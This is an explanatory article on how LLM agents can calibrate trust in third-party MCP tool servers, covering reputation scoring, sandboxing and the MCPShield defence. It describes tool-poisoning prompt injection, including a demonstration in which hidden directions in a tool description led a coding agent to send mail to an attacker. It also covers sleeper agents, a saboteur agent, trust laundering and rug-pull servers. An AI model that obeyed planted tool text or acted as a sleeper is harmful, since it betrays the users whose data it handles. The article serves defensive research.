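# How LLM agents should adjust their trust in third-party tools

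## Third-party tools and what it means to trust them

An LLM agent is a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, that a program runs in a loop in which the model chooses an action, calls a tool, reads the result and chooses again. A tool is software that does what a model cannot do by writing text, such as searching a mailbox, querying a database or changing a file. A company that builds both the agent and its tools can inspect everything the tools do. But many agents now use tools that other parties write and often host, and those tools can return wrong answers, change without notice or be used by an attacker. Research on how far an agent should trust such a tool, and how new evidence should change that trust, dates mostly from 2025 and 2026. It draws on computer security and on older work in psychology about people who supervise machines.

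Much of this research concerns the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard through which agents find and call outside tools. The AI company Anthropic introduced it in November 2024, and the other major model providers have since adopted it. Anyone can publish a tool server, a program that offers one or more tools, under a name in the protocol's public registry. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) counted 21,643 servers in that registry in August 2026. That count covers one directory and is weak evidence of how much the servers are used. *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol* (2026) covers 17 marketplaces, including one run by Tencent that listed 1,088 servers and one run by Baidu that listed 45,340. *Exposed by Design* (2026) looked for servers that respond over the open internet and confirmed only about 640 in July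 2026, a number it treats as a lower bound.

### One call from start to finish

Suppose a user connects an agent to an outside e-mail tool and asks the agent to find the invoice that an accountant sent last week and forward it to a colleague. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) describes a real example of such a connection. Metere's company develops an agent system called Enclawed, which uses the server that Google runs for Gmail.

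Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), a chapter of the official specification, describes a design centred on the host, the application that runs the agent, holds the user's permissions and passes calls to tools. Model Context Protocol gives Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code as an example of a host. The host opens a separate connection to each tool server through a component called a client. Each server, such as one for e-mail, should receive only the information it needs, while the full conversation stays with the host. The model never contacts a server itself; it writes a request, and the host controls whether the request is passed on.

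The sequence begins when the host requests the server's list of tools. The server returns a tool definition for each one. According to Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a definition contains a name, a plain-language description and an input format, and may include other fields, such as an output format and annotations about the tool's behaviour. The e-mail server might offer search, send and delete. The host puts these definitions into the model's context, the text that the model reads before it writes anything. The list can change later, and under the specification, servers should announce changes only to clients that have subscribed to them.

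The model picks the search tool from the definitions and writes the arguments, here the accountant's address and a range of dates. The host sends both to the server, ideally after giving the user a chance to refuse. The server opens the mailbox, looks for matching messages and does whatever else its operator has programmed. It then returns a tool result, here the text of the accountant's message, which the host adds to the model's context. The model reads it and starts a second call, to the send tool. The July 2026 revision of the protocol removed the opening handshake and the session that used to tie calls together, so each request now stands alone (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A host that needs a record of the server's past behaviour has to keep one itself.

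*MCPShield* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a defence for MCP agents, represents a tool call as C = ⟨d, x, y, τ⟩, where d is the definition, x the arguments, y the visible result and τ the execution trace. The trace covers everything the server's code did, including the files it changed and the other services it contacted. The agent's next state s′ depends on its current state s, its latest observation o and the call: s′ = F(s, o, C). The model writes only x. The server supplies d and y, and its code produces τ, which the protocol does not send back by default. In practice, then, the agent updates only on d, x and y, two of which come from the server whose conduct is in doubt.

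### Three points at which trust matters

The host gets the definitions of the e-mail tools from the e-mail server, and Metere points out that a typical host accepts the whole list as given and passes all of it to the model. Nothing in this exchange checks the descriptions against the code, so a tool described as "search messages" might also archive every message it finds. Kraishan found that the public registry's records do not include tool definitions, so the registry has no second copy to check against.

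The action itself is harder to check. The send tool can return "message sent" whether the server delivered the invoice only to the colleague or also sent a copy to a stranger. Zhou and colleagues note that a host can record the execution trace if it adds its own monitoring, and that this is feasible mainly where the user runs the server locally. Their threat model covers only that case. If the e-mail service runs on somebody else's computers, the trace stays there, and the user may learn of the extra copy only when its contents turn up elsewhere.

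The result may also be false. An empty search result may mean that the accountant sent nothing, that the server's index was out of date, or that the server's operator didn't want the user to see the message. The protocol lets a server declare an output format, and hosts should check results against it, but that verifies only the format, so an empty list can pass even if the message exists.

Tool definitions and results also carry a risk with no close parallel in older software. A language model receives the user's request, the definitions and the results as one body of text, and it can't reliably tell which parts to obey and which only to read. A sentence phrased as a command in a description or result can therefore lead the model to act as though the user had given that command.

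In April 2025, the security company Invariant Labs gave the name "tool poisoning" to the version of this attack that uses tool definitions. Its *MCP Security Notification* (2025) explains that the model reads a tool's complete description while users typically see a shortened one, so an attacker can hide instructions that only the model will see. In one experiment, the researchers connected Cursor, a coding agent, to a legitimate e-mail server and to a second server with a tool for adding numbers, whose description contained false directions about how to address e-mail. Cursor then sent the user's mail to the attacker's address, although the user had named a different recipient. The attack worked without Cursor having to call the adding tool. This was a demonstration on one product and gives no success rate, but it shows a limit of the protocol's design. Although separate connections stop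 one server from reading another's data, one server's text can still influence calls to another because all the definitions end up in the same context.

Results can carry hostile instructions even when the server's operator is honest. Anyone who knows the user's address can send an e-mail with commands in it, and a search tool that works correctly will return that e-mail. The user may therefore have good reason to trust the tool but not what it fetches. Such weaknesses arise wherever a model combines tools with text from unvetted sources. The software developer Simon Willison has stressed that they are not inherent to MCP.

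### Competence, integrity and permission

A tool can deserve trust in one respect and not in another. An agent has to consider both the tool's competence, or whether it is usually right, and its operator's integrity, or whether the operator means no harm. An e-mail search that skips attachments falls short on competence, even if the people who run it mean well. A send tool that delivers every message within a second but copies each one to a stranger is competent, but its operator lacks integrity.

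The distinction comes from research on trust between people. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, cites earlier work by Mayer, Davis and Schoorman that reduced the grounds of trust to ability, integrity and benevolence. In that scheme, integrity means keeping to principles that the other party accepts, and benevolence means having aims that agree with the other party's. The difference between those two seldom changes what a host should do about a tool server, so "integrity" here covers both.

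Competence and integrity require different evidence. The user can check competence by opening the mailbox and seeing whether the search missed anything. Most of the evidence about integrity is in the execution trace, which the agent does not receive. A faulty index produces errors whether or not anyone is relying on it, so a sample of past searches helps predict the next one. Past searches are less informative about integrity, because a hostile operator can choose when to act and may run an honest service until users depend on it.

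Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues (2025), in *Systematization of Knowledge*, make a related distinction across the whole MCP ecosystem between attacks by an adversary and harm from honest error. They also argue that the two are hard to separate in practice. An attacker who plants a document in a company's files can cause the model to make an honest mistake about what it may delete, and a model's mistake about a tool's inputs can expose private data with no attacker involved. A bad outcome alone therefore does not show which kind of failure caused it.

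Trust also differs from permission. Trust is a belief about a tool, whereas permission is what the host allows the tool, or the agent that calls it, to do. In Metere's example, connecting Enclawed to Gmail in the obvious way would have given the model every tool on the server's list, possibly including one that deletes all the user's mail. Metere's host instead admits the server and separately authorises a short list of its tools, such as those that search threads and create drafts. This guards against hostile text in an e-mail, which could steer the model into calling a destructive tool even on a well-run server, so the restriction need not express any doubt about Google. Permission can thus be much narrower than trust, but it can also be wider, as when a user clicks "allow" for a tool they know nothing about. Limiting permission doesn't fully solve the problem of trust either, since, as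 Metere acknowledges, an admitted server can still misbehave within the tools that the host has granted.

### Calibrated trust

Lee and See define trust as an attitude, specifically a person's expectation that someone else or a machine will help them reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is the behaviour that may follow. Trust influences reliance but doesn't fully determine it, because workload, time pressure and people's confidence in their own skill also affect it.

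Lee and See's central concept is calibration, the match between a person's trust in a machine and what the machine can do. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the machine's capabilities, and it leads to misuse. Their example is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground because its navigation system malfunctioned and the crew didn't intervene. Undertrust, which they call "distrust", is trust that falls short of the machine's capabilities. It leads people to leave good equipment unused, as some paper-mill operators did when they rejected automatic controllers.

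For an agent, calibrated trust means relying on a tool as much as its reliability on the task at hand justifies. Suppose an agent searches a user's messages for an invoice from their accountant. If the search often misses messages, the agent overtrusts it by telling the user that the accountant never wrote after a single search finds nothing. If the search almost never fails, the agent undertrusts it by asking the user to confirm every result, and the user might as well look for the invoice without the agent.

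The same review describes two refinements that matter for tools that change. Functional specificity is how finely an agent's trust distinguishes between the parts of a system. The e-mail server may be dependable at finding messages by sender but poor at finding words inside a scanned attachment, and one overall rating would hide this. Temporal specificity is how closely trust follows changes in capability over time. An agent with low temporal specificity would still trust the search tool as much as it did last month, even after an update had broken it.

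Lee and See's review is about people and machines, so it offers only an analogy for LLM agents. The trusting party is now a language model, perhaps with a host that keeps a score for it, and findings about how pilots or factory operators form attitudes may not transfer. A third-party tool may also be built to appear sound while it serves someone else, whereas the ship's navigation system simply failed. Calibration works most naturally for competence, because an agent can match its trust to a tool's error rate. It is less clear what the agent should match its trust to when it is unsure of an operator's intentions.

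### Four views and three disputes

Researchers and developers have proposed four ways to handle the problem. One is to learn from each tool's record, so that an agent relies more on tools that have worked well and less on those that have failed. Another is to verify who made the tool and check that neither its definition nor its code has changed since approval. A third is to limit what any tool can do, so that the host can limit the damage even when it cannot establish that a tool is trustworthy. The fourth is to let a person decide, usually by approving a tool or a particular call beforehand.

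Many systems combine these approaches, but their advocates disagree on three questions. The first is whether agents can judge tool results, since an agent that cannot tell a good search from a bad one can learn little from its experience with the tool. The second is whether a good record predicts good behaviour, since the operator of the e-mail server may know how much the user relies on it and could exploit that. The third is whether a trusted tool should get more permissions, for example whether a year of accurate searches justifies letting the same server send mail without asking.

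## The case for learning trust from a tool's record

A user who connects an agent to an outside e-mail server has little evidence at first of how reliable its tools are. The tool definitions come from the server itself, and nobody can inspect every server in the public registry. Even a careful inspection shows only how a tool works that day. A week later the operator may update the search index, or the mailbox may grow until searches that used to work begin to miss messages.

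A record of past calls reflects such changes because every new call adds to it. It also comes from the user's own mail rather than a test set, and it includes honest mistakes, which a check of the operator's identity would miss. Tools with similar descriptions can perform quite differently, and an agent that relied equally on all of them would ignore those differences. Those who favour learning from the record therefore want an agent to rely modestly on a new tool at first, then more or less as evidence comes in.

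Engineers have long used the record of an unreliable part to decide how much to rely on it. A navigation system, for instance, can give a sensor less weight when its readings turn out to be noisy. Samani and Atkeson (2026), in *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility*, review such methods and argue that robots and other automated systems should use them to adapt their reliance on an LLM. Extending this argument to the tools that an LLM calls is an inference. It seems fair when a tool is merely fallible, since the methods need only a history of outcomes and some way to tell good ones from bad. But it may not hold when a tool's operator has reasons to deceive, because the review is about error rather than deceit.

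The review lists six decisions that a system can adjust. For a mail search, an agent would decide whether to use this tool or another, how much weight to give its result relative to other information, when to call it, whether to check a result before acting on it, whether to keep using an earlier result, and which options to leave open to the tool. Each adjustment requires a fallback. Learning that its search tool is poor doesn't help an agent that has no second search, no way to check results, and no user to ask.

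The evidence that such adjustment helps is emerging and limited, according to Samani and Atkeson. In one of their examples, a program called BORA searches for the best settings of an experiment and requests suggestions from an LLM when its search stalls. It does this sooner if earlier suggestions worked well. The best values it found were up to 67% higher than those found by an optimiser that relied on the LLM alone. Another program, CALIPER, tests an LLM's advice against measured results before using it. It did as well as a version that always followed the advice when the advice was good, and better when it was bad.

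### Turning outcomes into a score

If the host records whether each call to a tool succeeded, the simplest score is the share of successful calls, but a tool with one success and no failures would score 100%. The usual remedy is a Beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each success rate is given the record. *The Beta Reputation System* (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002) used it to rate traders in online markets.

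Two numbers, a and b, determine the shape of the curve. Both start at 1, which makes every success rate equally plausible. A good call adds 1 to a, a bad call adds 1 to b, and the trust score is the mean of the curve, a/(a+b). A new tool therefore starts at 0.5, and after seven good calls and one bad one it has a = 8, b = 2 and a score of 0.8. The curve narrows as a+b grows, so a score near 0.8 is much more reliable after a thousand calls than after ten.

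This version treats a call from last year like a call from this morning, and a failure as no weightier than a success. Nipu, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Trust-Gated Capability Control*, change both. A forgetting factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks the old totals before each new call goes in (Jøsang and Ismail already had such a factor), and a penalty ω, at least 1, makes a failure count for more. The update is then:

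- after a good call, a becomes γa + 1 and b becomes γb;
- after a bad call, a becomes γa and b becomes γb + ω.

With γ = 0.98, a call loses half its weight after about 34 further calls. The starting values fade in the same way.

If the tool succeeds with a fixed probability ρ, the score settles near a value that is easy to work out. On average, each call adds ρ to a and ω(1 − ρ) to b, while the old totals shrink by the factor γ. The totals stop changing when a = γa + ρ and b = γb + ω(1 − ρ), so that a = ρ/(1 − γ) and b = ω(1 − ρ)/(1 − γ). In the ratio a/(a+b) the term 1 − γ cancels, which leaves

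T* = ρ / (ρ + ω(1 − ρ)).

For a tool that succeeds nine times in ten, with ω = 3, the formula gives a score of 0.9/(0.9 + 0.3) = 0.75. If the tool's reliability drops to 0.3, the score falls to about 0.13. The forgetting factor affects only how fast the score reaches that value. In a simulation by Nipu and colleagues, the scores came within 0.007 of the formula on average. This confirms the algebra, but the simulation involved no real tools.

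The tool with a score of 0.75 works 90% of the time, so a host that reads the score as a probability will trust the tool too little. That bias may be sensible where failures do serious harm. But before calculating expected loss, the host should convert the score back to a probability with ρ = ωT/(1 + (ω − 1)T), which gives 0.9 here.

Nipu and colleagues score LLM agents in a team, rather than tools, and feed the scores into a controller that grants and withdraws permissions. In *DynaTrust*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) also score agents, but to find sleepers, which work normally until a trigger makes them act maliciously. Their system has no forgetting factor, starts every agent at 1.0 and penalises unsafe acts heavily. An auditing model screens each instruction one agent sends another, and other agents vote on the doubtful ones. When an agent's score drops below 0.3, the system replaces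 it with a clean copy.

Li and colleagues tested DynaTrust, which tolerates isolated failures, on programming tasks mixed with attacks, using four agent frameworks and five models. On average it blocked 92.4% of attacks, and the teams completed 84.9% of the harmless tasks, compared with 85.4% with no defence. Its false-flag rate was 2.2%. A stricter rule, which removed an agent at its first failed check, blocked 94.8% of attacks but cut completed tasks to 66.5% and raised the false-flag rate to 15.3%. Using the agents' history seems to help, since without it the system blocked only 75% to 88% of attacks, depending on the framework and model.

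However, waiting for evidence gives a malicious agent time to do harm. In a case study of 100 turns that included 20 attacks, the malicious agent attacked as early as turn 7 and kept its place until turn 69.

Trust scores also help only if agents act on them. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026), five LLM agents negotiated with one another over 20 games while one of them secretly tried to prevent any deal. After each game, the agents counted the good and bad conduct they had seen in each of the others, and Jøsang and Ismail's formula turned the counts into scores. In the main setting, honest agents gave the saboteur the lowest score in roughly 89% to 95% of assessments. But agents that received the scores without instructions on how to use them did not reach significantly more deals than agents with no scores. In a second setting, instructions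 raised Grok 4.1 Fast's agreement rate from 35.5% to 68.5% but made almost no difference to Gemini 2.5 Flash's.

Although the result concerns negotiating partners rather than tools, it is a reason for the host to apply a trust score by a fixed rule instead of placing the score in the model's context. The choice of rule also matters, because a cut-off at 0.3, like the one in DynaTrust, would have missed the saboteur in the main setting even though the ranking was nearly always right. The saboteur's score stayed between 0.42 and 0.51, close to the neutral starting point, because the agents reported little negative evidence about it, while the honest parties' scores rose to between 0.75 and 0.80.

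### Rare failures and large losses

Suppose a tool that sends mail has a long clean record. With γ = 0.98, its good calls can add up to at most a = 1/(1 − γ) = 50. It has reached that ceiling, with b = 0 and a score of 1, when the user discovers that the server has copied an invoice to a stranger. With ω = 3, the update gives a = 49 and b = 3, so the score falls to 49/52, or about 0.94. It would take 15 such failures in a row for the score to fall below one half.

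A larger penalty would be too harsh on minor failures. For this one failure to bring the score down to 0.5, ω would have to be 49. With that penalty, a tool that botches one harmless search in fifty would also settle at 0.5, since 0.98/(0.98 + 49 × 0.02) = 0.5. The host cannot respond properly to both kinds of failure using one number, so it needs a separate veto that suspends a tool after a grave violation, whatever its score. It must reserve the veto for grave violations, because applying it to every failed check amounts to the strict rule under which Li and colleagues' teams completed far fewer tasks.

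Samani and Atkeson similarly recommend that errors that matter even when rare be handled by a mechanism that works however often the component errs, such as a validator that never approves a plan that breaks the rules. A host could, for example, refuse to pass on any request to send mail to someone the user has not named. This would catch a wrong address in the request, but not a copy that the server makes on its own.

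A veto that follows a violation does not protect the first victim, so the host must also decide whether a clean record is good enough to justify the risk. Suppose a good call brings benefit B, a bad call causes loss L, and a call goes bad with probability p. Using the tool is then better on average than doing without it when (1 − p)B is greater than pL, or equivalently when p is below B/(B + L).

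The more calls a tool completes without a failure, the lower the upper bound the host can put on its failure probability. A tool that fails with probability p completes n calls without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. So after n calls without a failure, the host can put a 95% upper bound of roughly 3/n on p.

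The two formulas support learning from the record for everyday tasks. If the loss from a missed message is nine times the benefit of a successful search, p must be below 1 in 10, and about 30 clean searches are enough. If the loss is 99 times the benefit, the host needs about 300. But for a tool that can send out confidential files, B might be 1 and L might be 10,000. Then p must be below 1 in 10,001, and the host needs about 30,000 clean calls, which takes four years at 20 calls a day. If the host used the mean of the Beta distribution instead of the 95% bound, it would still need about 10,000.

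Even these numbers rest on the assumptions that all calls carry the same risk, that one failure does not make another more likely, that the tool stays the same throughout, and that nobody behind it is choosing when it should fail. Forgetting old calls also means that a score cannot both react quickly and certify very rare failures. With γ = 0.98, the score never rests on more than the equivalent of 50 calls, which is too few to support a claim about one failure in ten thousand. To hold the equivalent of 30,000 calls, γ would have to be about 0.99997. With ω = 3, a tool with a full clean record that suddenly broke would then have to fail some 8,600 times in a row before its score fell below one half.

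### Separate scores, honest checks and new tools

Suppose a mail server succeeds in 891 of 900 searches by sender but in only 60 of 100 searches for words inside scanned attachments. Its overall success rate is 95%, which overstates its reliability for attachments by 35 percentage points. Samani and Atkeson warn that a reliability estimate holds only for the kinds of input that produced it. So the host should keep one score per task, or at least one per tool and type of request, and collect fresh evidence after a known update.

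The gain from keeping separate trust scores depends on how much the candidates differ. Xia and Wang (2026), in *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?*, examined published logs from AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated apps for things like phone calls, notes and payments. The logs covered 14 agents that each attempted the same 168 tasks across seven apps. The best agent overall completed 48.8% of the tasks. Choosing the best agent for each app would have raised this to 54.2%. The gain was about four points on a graded score instead of pass or fail, and it shrank to one on a harder set of 380 tasks. Xia and Wang picked the best agents and measured the gain on the same logs, which probably overstates the gain a little. Their agents also come from a handful of similar models, and tools by unrelated developers may differ more.

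Every score also depends on whether the host labels outcomes correctly. Samani and Atkeson illustrate the danger with a 2023 experiment by Valmeekam and colleagues, in which GPT-4 judged 100 plans for rearranging blocks, 55 of them valid. It accepted 54 of the valid plans, but also 38 of the 45 invalid ones. A host that used those verdicts as its record would have credited the planner with 92 successes instead of 55. GPT-4 is an old model, but any lenient judge would inflate a tool's record in the same way.

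The same experiment shows why the host should record how a component performed before anything else corrected its output. GPT-4's first plans were valid for 40 of 100 problems. After a separate checking program sent the faulty ones back for revision, 88 were valid, but that figure measures the planner and the checker together. Likewise, if an agent's first mail search misses the invoice and a reworded search finds it, the host should record the first call as a failure.

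A host may stop checking a tool that has a good record, and then it will not notice if the tool gets worse. Similarly, a host that abandons a poor tool will not learn if it is later fixed. Samani and Atkeson recommend checking a random sample of results even when the error rate is low, and sending some requests to alternative tools. A second tool is a useful check only if its errors are independent of the first tool's, since two search tools that read the same outdated index will give the same wrong answers.

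The host must choose a starting score for a tool with no record. Jøsang and Ismail use a neutral 0.5 to represent ignorance, and eight calls without a failure raise it to 0.9. That is generous, because a tool that fails one call in ten has a 43% chance of getting through its first eight without a failure. DynaTrust starts agents at 1.0, which suits a team whose members the owner has picked but would be rash for a stranger's server. Starting close to zero is safe, but the host may then never call the tool, which would leave it without a record.

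The usual solution is to gather evidence where mistakes do little harm. The host can run the new search on messages whose location the user already knows, or run it beside the old search for a week and compare the results. It can also base its decisions on a cautious lower estimate of the success rate, which rises as evidence comes in, instead of on the mean. These trials provide evidence only about requests like the ones tried, so a week of searches doesn't show how well the tool sends messages.

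### Reports from other users

One user may take a month to collect thirty clean searches, but a thousand users could collect them in minutes, so pooling is the obvious solution when each user has only a short record. The Beta model makes pooling easy. Jøsang and Ismail add up everyone's good and bad experiences with the same target. They also let a single report be partly good and partly bad, and give more weight to reports about valuable transactions, so that a hundred trivial sales don't hide one large fraud.

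The system can discount a report according to the reporter's reputation, since not every reporter deserves equal weight. Suppose the host has had eight good experiences and no bad ones with another user's advice, and this user reports 20 clean calls to a mail server. Under the system's formula, those 20 calls count as about 5.3. The same report from an unknown user counts for nothing, which makes the simplest kind of fake review less effective. A reviewer can still build a reputation with honest reports and then submit fake ones.

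Online markets had this problem by 2002. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had earned good ratings, partly through honest sales and partly by praising each other, and the sale fell through only because the buyer became suspicious. Jøsang and Ismail conclude that reputation is an asset its owner can cash in through one profitable fraud.

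Honest participants distort the record as well. Yu and Singh, in *Distributed Reputation Management for Electronic Commerce*, cite a finding by Resnick and colleagues that eBay ratings were almost always positive and that buyers' and sellers' ratings closely tracked each other. This suggests that people returned good ratings, avoided giving bad ones, and retaliated when they received them. Automatic reports from agents might avoid some of this, since a host has no reason to overrate a mail server. But a host can report only the failures it notices, and attackers can run agents that send false reports.

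Modern systems therefore test other agents' reports against an agent's own experience. *Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes RAPS, in which each agent keeps Beta scores for the others and may ask witnesses about them. The agent compares a witness's report with its own current belief, allowing for the uncertainty in both. If the gap is too large, the agent lowers its trust in the witness and normally ignores the report unless it already trusts that witness. Accepted reports count for less than the agent's own observations.

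In one test, five agents, three of them adversarial, answered general-knowledge questions. RAPS reached 83.0% accuracy with its reputation system and 33.3% without it. The reputation system combines first-hand checks with witness reports, so these figures do not show how much the reports added. Comparing reports with one's own belief is also least effective where a user needs the reports most, because someone who has never used a mail server has only a vague belief about it, and almost any report is compatible with that.

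An operator with a bad record can also return under a new name, which Jøsang and Ismail list among the main problems of reputation systems. The operator gains whenever a newcomer's starting score is higher than its current score. If newcomers start at a neutral 0.5, any server below 0.5 gains by registering again, and if they start at 1.0, almost every server does. Lowering the starting score reduces this incentive but puts honest newcomers at a disadvantage. An attacker can also register many names at once and have them vouch for one another, which is known as a Sybil attack. Xia and Wang cite a 2005 proof that no reputation system that treats all participants alike can rule out such attacks. Pooled evidence, including shared server signatures like those MCPShield uses, is therefore only as reliable as the host's ability to identify who is reporting and whom the report is about.

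### Borrowing evidence from other tasks

If a host scores a tool separately on each task, many of the scores will be based on almost no data. The host can fill the gaps by letting a tool's results on one task count a little towards its score on a related task. An agent that handles payments well, for example, will probably handle shared expenses well too. Xia and Wang studied when this helps and what risks it creates. Their estimate gives each attempt at the task being scored a weight of 1 and each attempt at a related task a smaller weight, β.

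Xia and Wang tested borrowing in simulations with 12 agents and four skills. They measured regret, the average gap in competence between the agent the system chose for a skill and the best one available. When the agents differed strongly and had only one attempt each per skill, borrowing cut regret from 0.176 to 0.107. The advantage faded as direct evidence accumulated. Setting β to 0.1 gave nearly all of the gain, so they used that cautious value for the rest of the study.

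Xia and Wang then added an attacker to the AppWorld data. It had a perfect record on the notes app, where success is easy, and had never attempted a phone task. The honest agents' performance on the two apps was highly correlated (0.86), so using an agent's record on one to predict its performance on the other looked legitimate. With n perfect attempts at notes and none at phone tasks, the attacker's phone score is (β × n × 1)/(β × n), which equals 1 for any β above zero, even after a single notes task. The system sent the phone tasks to an agent that could not do them, and regret rose from 0 to 0.94. Xia and Wang call this laundering, because real successes at one task become an unearned reputation for another. Attestation of the record does not help, since the record is genuine.

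The attack also worked when the attacker returned under a new identity or split its record among several identities. Limiting how much evidence an agent could bring did not stop it, because the amount of evidence, n, cancels out of the formula. Capping the borrowed share also failed, as did allowing borrowing only between tasks with correlated results, because the tasks in this attack were correlated. Flagging agents with a perfect record on one task and no record on the other identified the attacker every time, but this can stop the attack only if the system acts on the flag.

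The rule that did work bars an agent from borrowing for a task until it has attempted that task at least once. It brought the damage back to zero. An attacker can get around the rule by deliberately failing one phone task, but it then needs 64 successful notes tasks to regain the top score, and after two or more failures even 64 were not enough. Xia and Wang acknowledge that the rule makes the attack harder but does not prevent it.

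Part of the weakness is that the estimate has no starting values. If a and b began at 1, as in Jøsang and Ismail's model, a single borrowed success at β = 0.1 would give the attacker 1.1/2.1, or about 0.52, and 24 of them would give 0.77. A patient attacker could still build up trust, but it would take more than one attempt. Xia and Wang did not include this change among the four defences they compared.

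Xia and Wang studied agents on tasks whose success a program could check. Many tool calls have no such check, so a host would have less reliable evidence than they did. An operator could also manipulate a tool's score. On a mail server that offers both search and send, searches are frequent and harmless, and the operator can easily make them work perfectly. If the host lets successful searches raise the send tool's score, the operator can use them to earn trust for the dangerous tool.

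## A system that checks tool servers before, during and after use

A host can base a trust score only on what it sees, usually just the tool result, and only after the agent has made real calls with the user's real mail. MCPShield, the defence that Zhou and colleagues built for agents using MCP, tries to address both limitations. It tests a new server with invented requests, records what the server's code does during real calls, and periodically reviews the record for signs of change. Zhou and colleagues call this adaptive trust calibration, and they measured how many malicious servers each stage caught.

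### Mock calls before the first real one

When a user connects a new server, MCPShield gives a language model each tool's definition and asks it for plausible arguments, by default four sets per tool. None of these contain the user's own data. For a mail search, they might be made-up senders and dates. MCPShield sends mock calls with these arguments to the server, and the model judges each result separately. The model returns "deny" if the result contains malicious text or text that reads like an instruction, or if the tool's behaviour doesn't match its definition.

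The deny score is the share of all mock calls to the server's tools that receive this verdict. MCPShield rejects the server if the score exceeds a threshold, which Zhou and colleagues set at 0.5. Otherwise the model looks at all the definitions and results together and decides whether to trust the server.

The second, overall judgement matters because an average can hide one bad tool. Suppose a mail server offers search, send and delete tools, and all four mock calls to the send tool look malicious while the other eight calls look fine. The deny score is then 4/12, or 0.33, and the server stays under the threshold. An attacker could lower the score further by adding harmless tools. Only the overall judgement can catch such a server before its first real call.

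### A boundary and a log

If the server passes, MCPShield runs its real calls in a sandbox, an environment that restricts what the code can reach. By default, the sandbox permits no files or network addresses. For each call, a model decides which internet domains the tool needs, such as the mail provider's domain for an email search. The sandbox blocks everything else.

MCPShield also logs what the code does, including the connections it opens, the files it reads or writes and the other programs it starts. An event that breaks the rules leads to immediate rejection. If any event is not on an approved list, a model checks the log for suspicious events.

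The host thus gets part of the execution trace. If the send tool tried to upload a copy of an invoice to a stranger's website, the sandbox would block the connection. A copy sent through the mail provider would be harder to stop, because the tool needs that connection to send email. The model would have to detect the extra recipient, which it could do only if the log listed that recipient.

### A review of the record

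The third stage looks for changes that no single call would reveal. MCPShield treats the first B calls as a baseline and, every K calls after that, has a model compare recent behaviour with it. Zhou and colleagues used B = 5 and K = 3, so the reviews would come after calls 8, 11 and 14. The model rates the change from 1 to 5, with 4 as the threshold for rejecting the server. It also lists the signs it found, chosen from a fixed set of 11 that includes contact with a new domain, a request for a password-like key and a jump in errors.

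The model is instructed not to treat change alone as malicious, and to give a high rating only if a tool's behaviour conflicts with its description or has risky side effects. Without that rule, the review would reject many honest servers. Kraishan found that 51.1% of the registry's servers with more than one version had changed what they advertised between versions, and 4.2% had moved to a different host under the same name.

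At this stage, MCPShield uses good calls as a standard for judging later ones and then decides whether to keep or reject the server, whereas the Beta model raises a tool's score after every good call. MCPShield's timing creates two weaknesses. A server that misbehaves from the first call can make bad behaviour part of its own baseline. One that turns hostile at call 9 gets three harmful calls in before the next review, with only the sandbox protecting the user during those calls.

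Zhou and colleagues also propose a collaborative defence but report no test of it. Users could choose to share signatures of servers that MCPShield has identified as malicious, along with evidence of how those servers changed. Other users could then reject the same server before it misbehaves on their own machines. Sharing would also spread mistakes, since a false alarm on one machine could lead many users to reject a harmless server.

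### Which stage caught the attacks

Zhou and colleagues tested MCPShield on 76 malicious servers from six attack suites:

- MCPSafetyBench (18 servers) includes a finance tool whose description tells the agent to run unauthorised commands as part of a supposed compliance audit.
- MCPSecBench (12) includes look-alike tools that claim priority over the genuine ones.
- DemonAgent (10) includes a banking server that returns encoded data and leaves hidden files behind.
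- MCP-Artifact (10) includes a weather tool whose description causes temperatures to be misreported.
- Adaptive Attack (10) adds text meant to mislead the model that does the checking.
- Rug Pull (16) covers post-approval changes, such as a weather server that switches to malicious tools somewhere between the fifth and fifteenth call.

The researchers ran every suite with six models and measured the defence rate, which is 100% minus the attack success rate. The rate averaged 10.05% without MCPShield and 95.30% with it. The lowest rate with MCPShield for any model and suite was 72%, for GPT-4o-mini on DemonAgent.

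Zhou and colleagues also credited each catch to the stage that made it. Averaged over the six models, the stages caught these shares of the malicious servers:

| Suite | Mock calls | Sandbox and log | Review of the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCPSafetyBench | 90.4% | 3.4% | switched off |
| MCPSecBench | 85.6% | 9.8% | switched off |
| DemonAgent | 88.0% | 7.3% | switched off |
| MCP-Artifact | 83.9% | 13.6% | switched off |
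| Adaptive Attack | 65.9% | 34.1% | switched off |
| Rug Pull | 25.3% | 47.0% | 17.7% |

Zhou and colleagues disabled the review in the first five suites, so the 0% results published for it there don't measure how well it works. In the Rug Pull suite, its share ranged from 1.4% with GPT-4o-mini to 26.7% with Gemini 3 Flash. The part of MCPShield that learns over time therefore contributed the least, even against the attacks it was designed for.

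That comparison somewhat understates the review's effectiveness, because the review only checks servers that the other stages have missed. The mock calls and the sandbox together caught about 72% of the Rug Pull servers. The review then caught nearly two thirds of the rest, although this varied from about one seventh with GPT-4o-mini to seven eighths with DeepSeek V3.2. These fractions are rough because the suite has 16 attack patterns, and only a handful of servers reached the review in each run.

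The 25.3% credited to mock calls in the Rug Pull suite is puzzling, because mock calls should reveal nothing wrong with a server that hasn't yet turned malicious. The mock calls may have counted towards the switch and triggered it early, or the model may have rejected servers for poor reasons. With Qwen3-235B, mock calls led to the rejection of 23.8% of the Rug Pull servers, while MCPShield rejected 29.4% of harmless servers in a separate test. Kimi K2's rates were 2.4% and 3.5%. For these two models, the early catches could all be false alarms that happened to hit malicious servers. The other four models rejected Rug Pull servers at this stage much more often than harmless ones, so false alarms alone probably don't explain their results.

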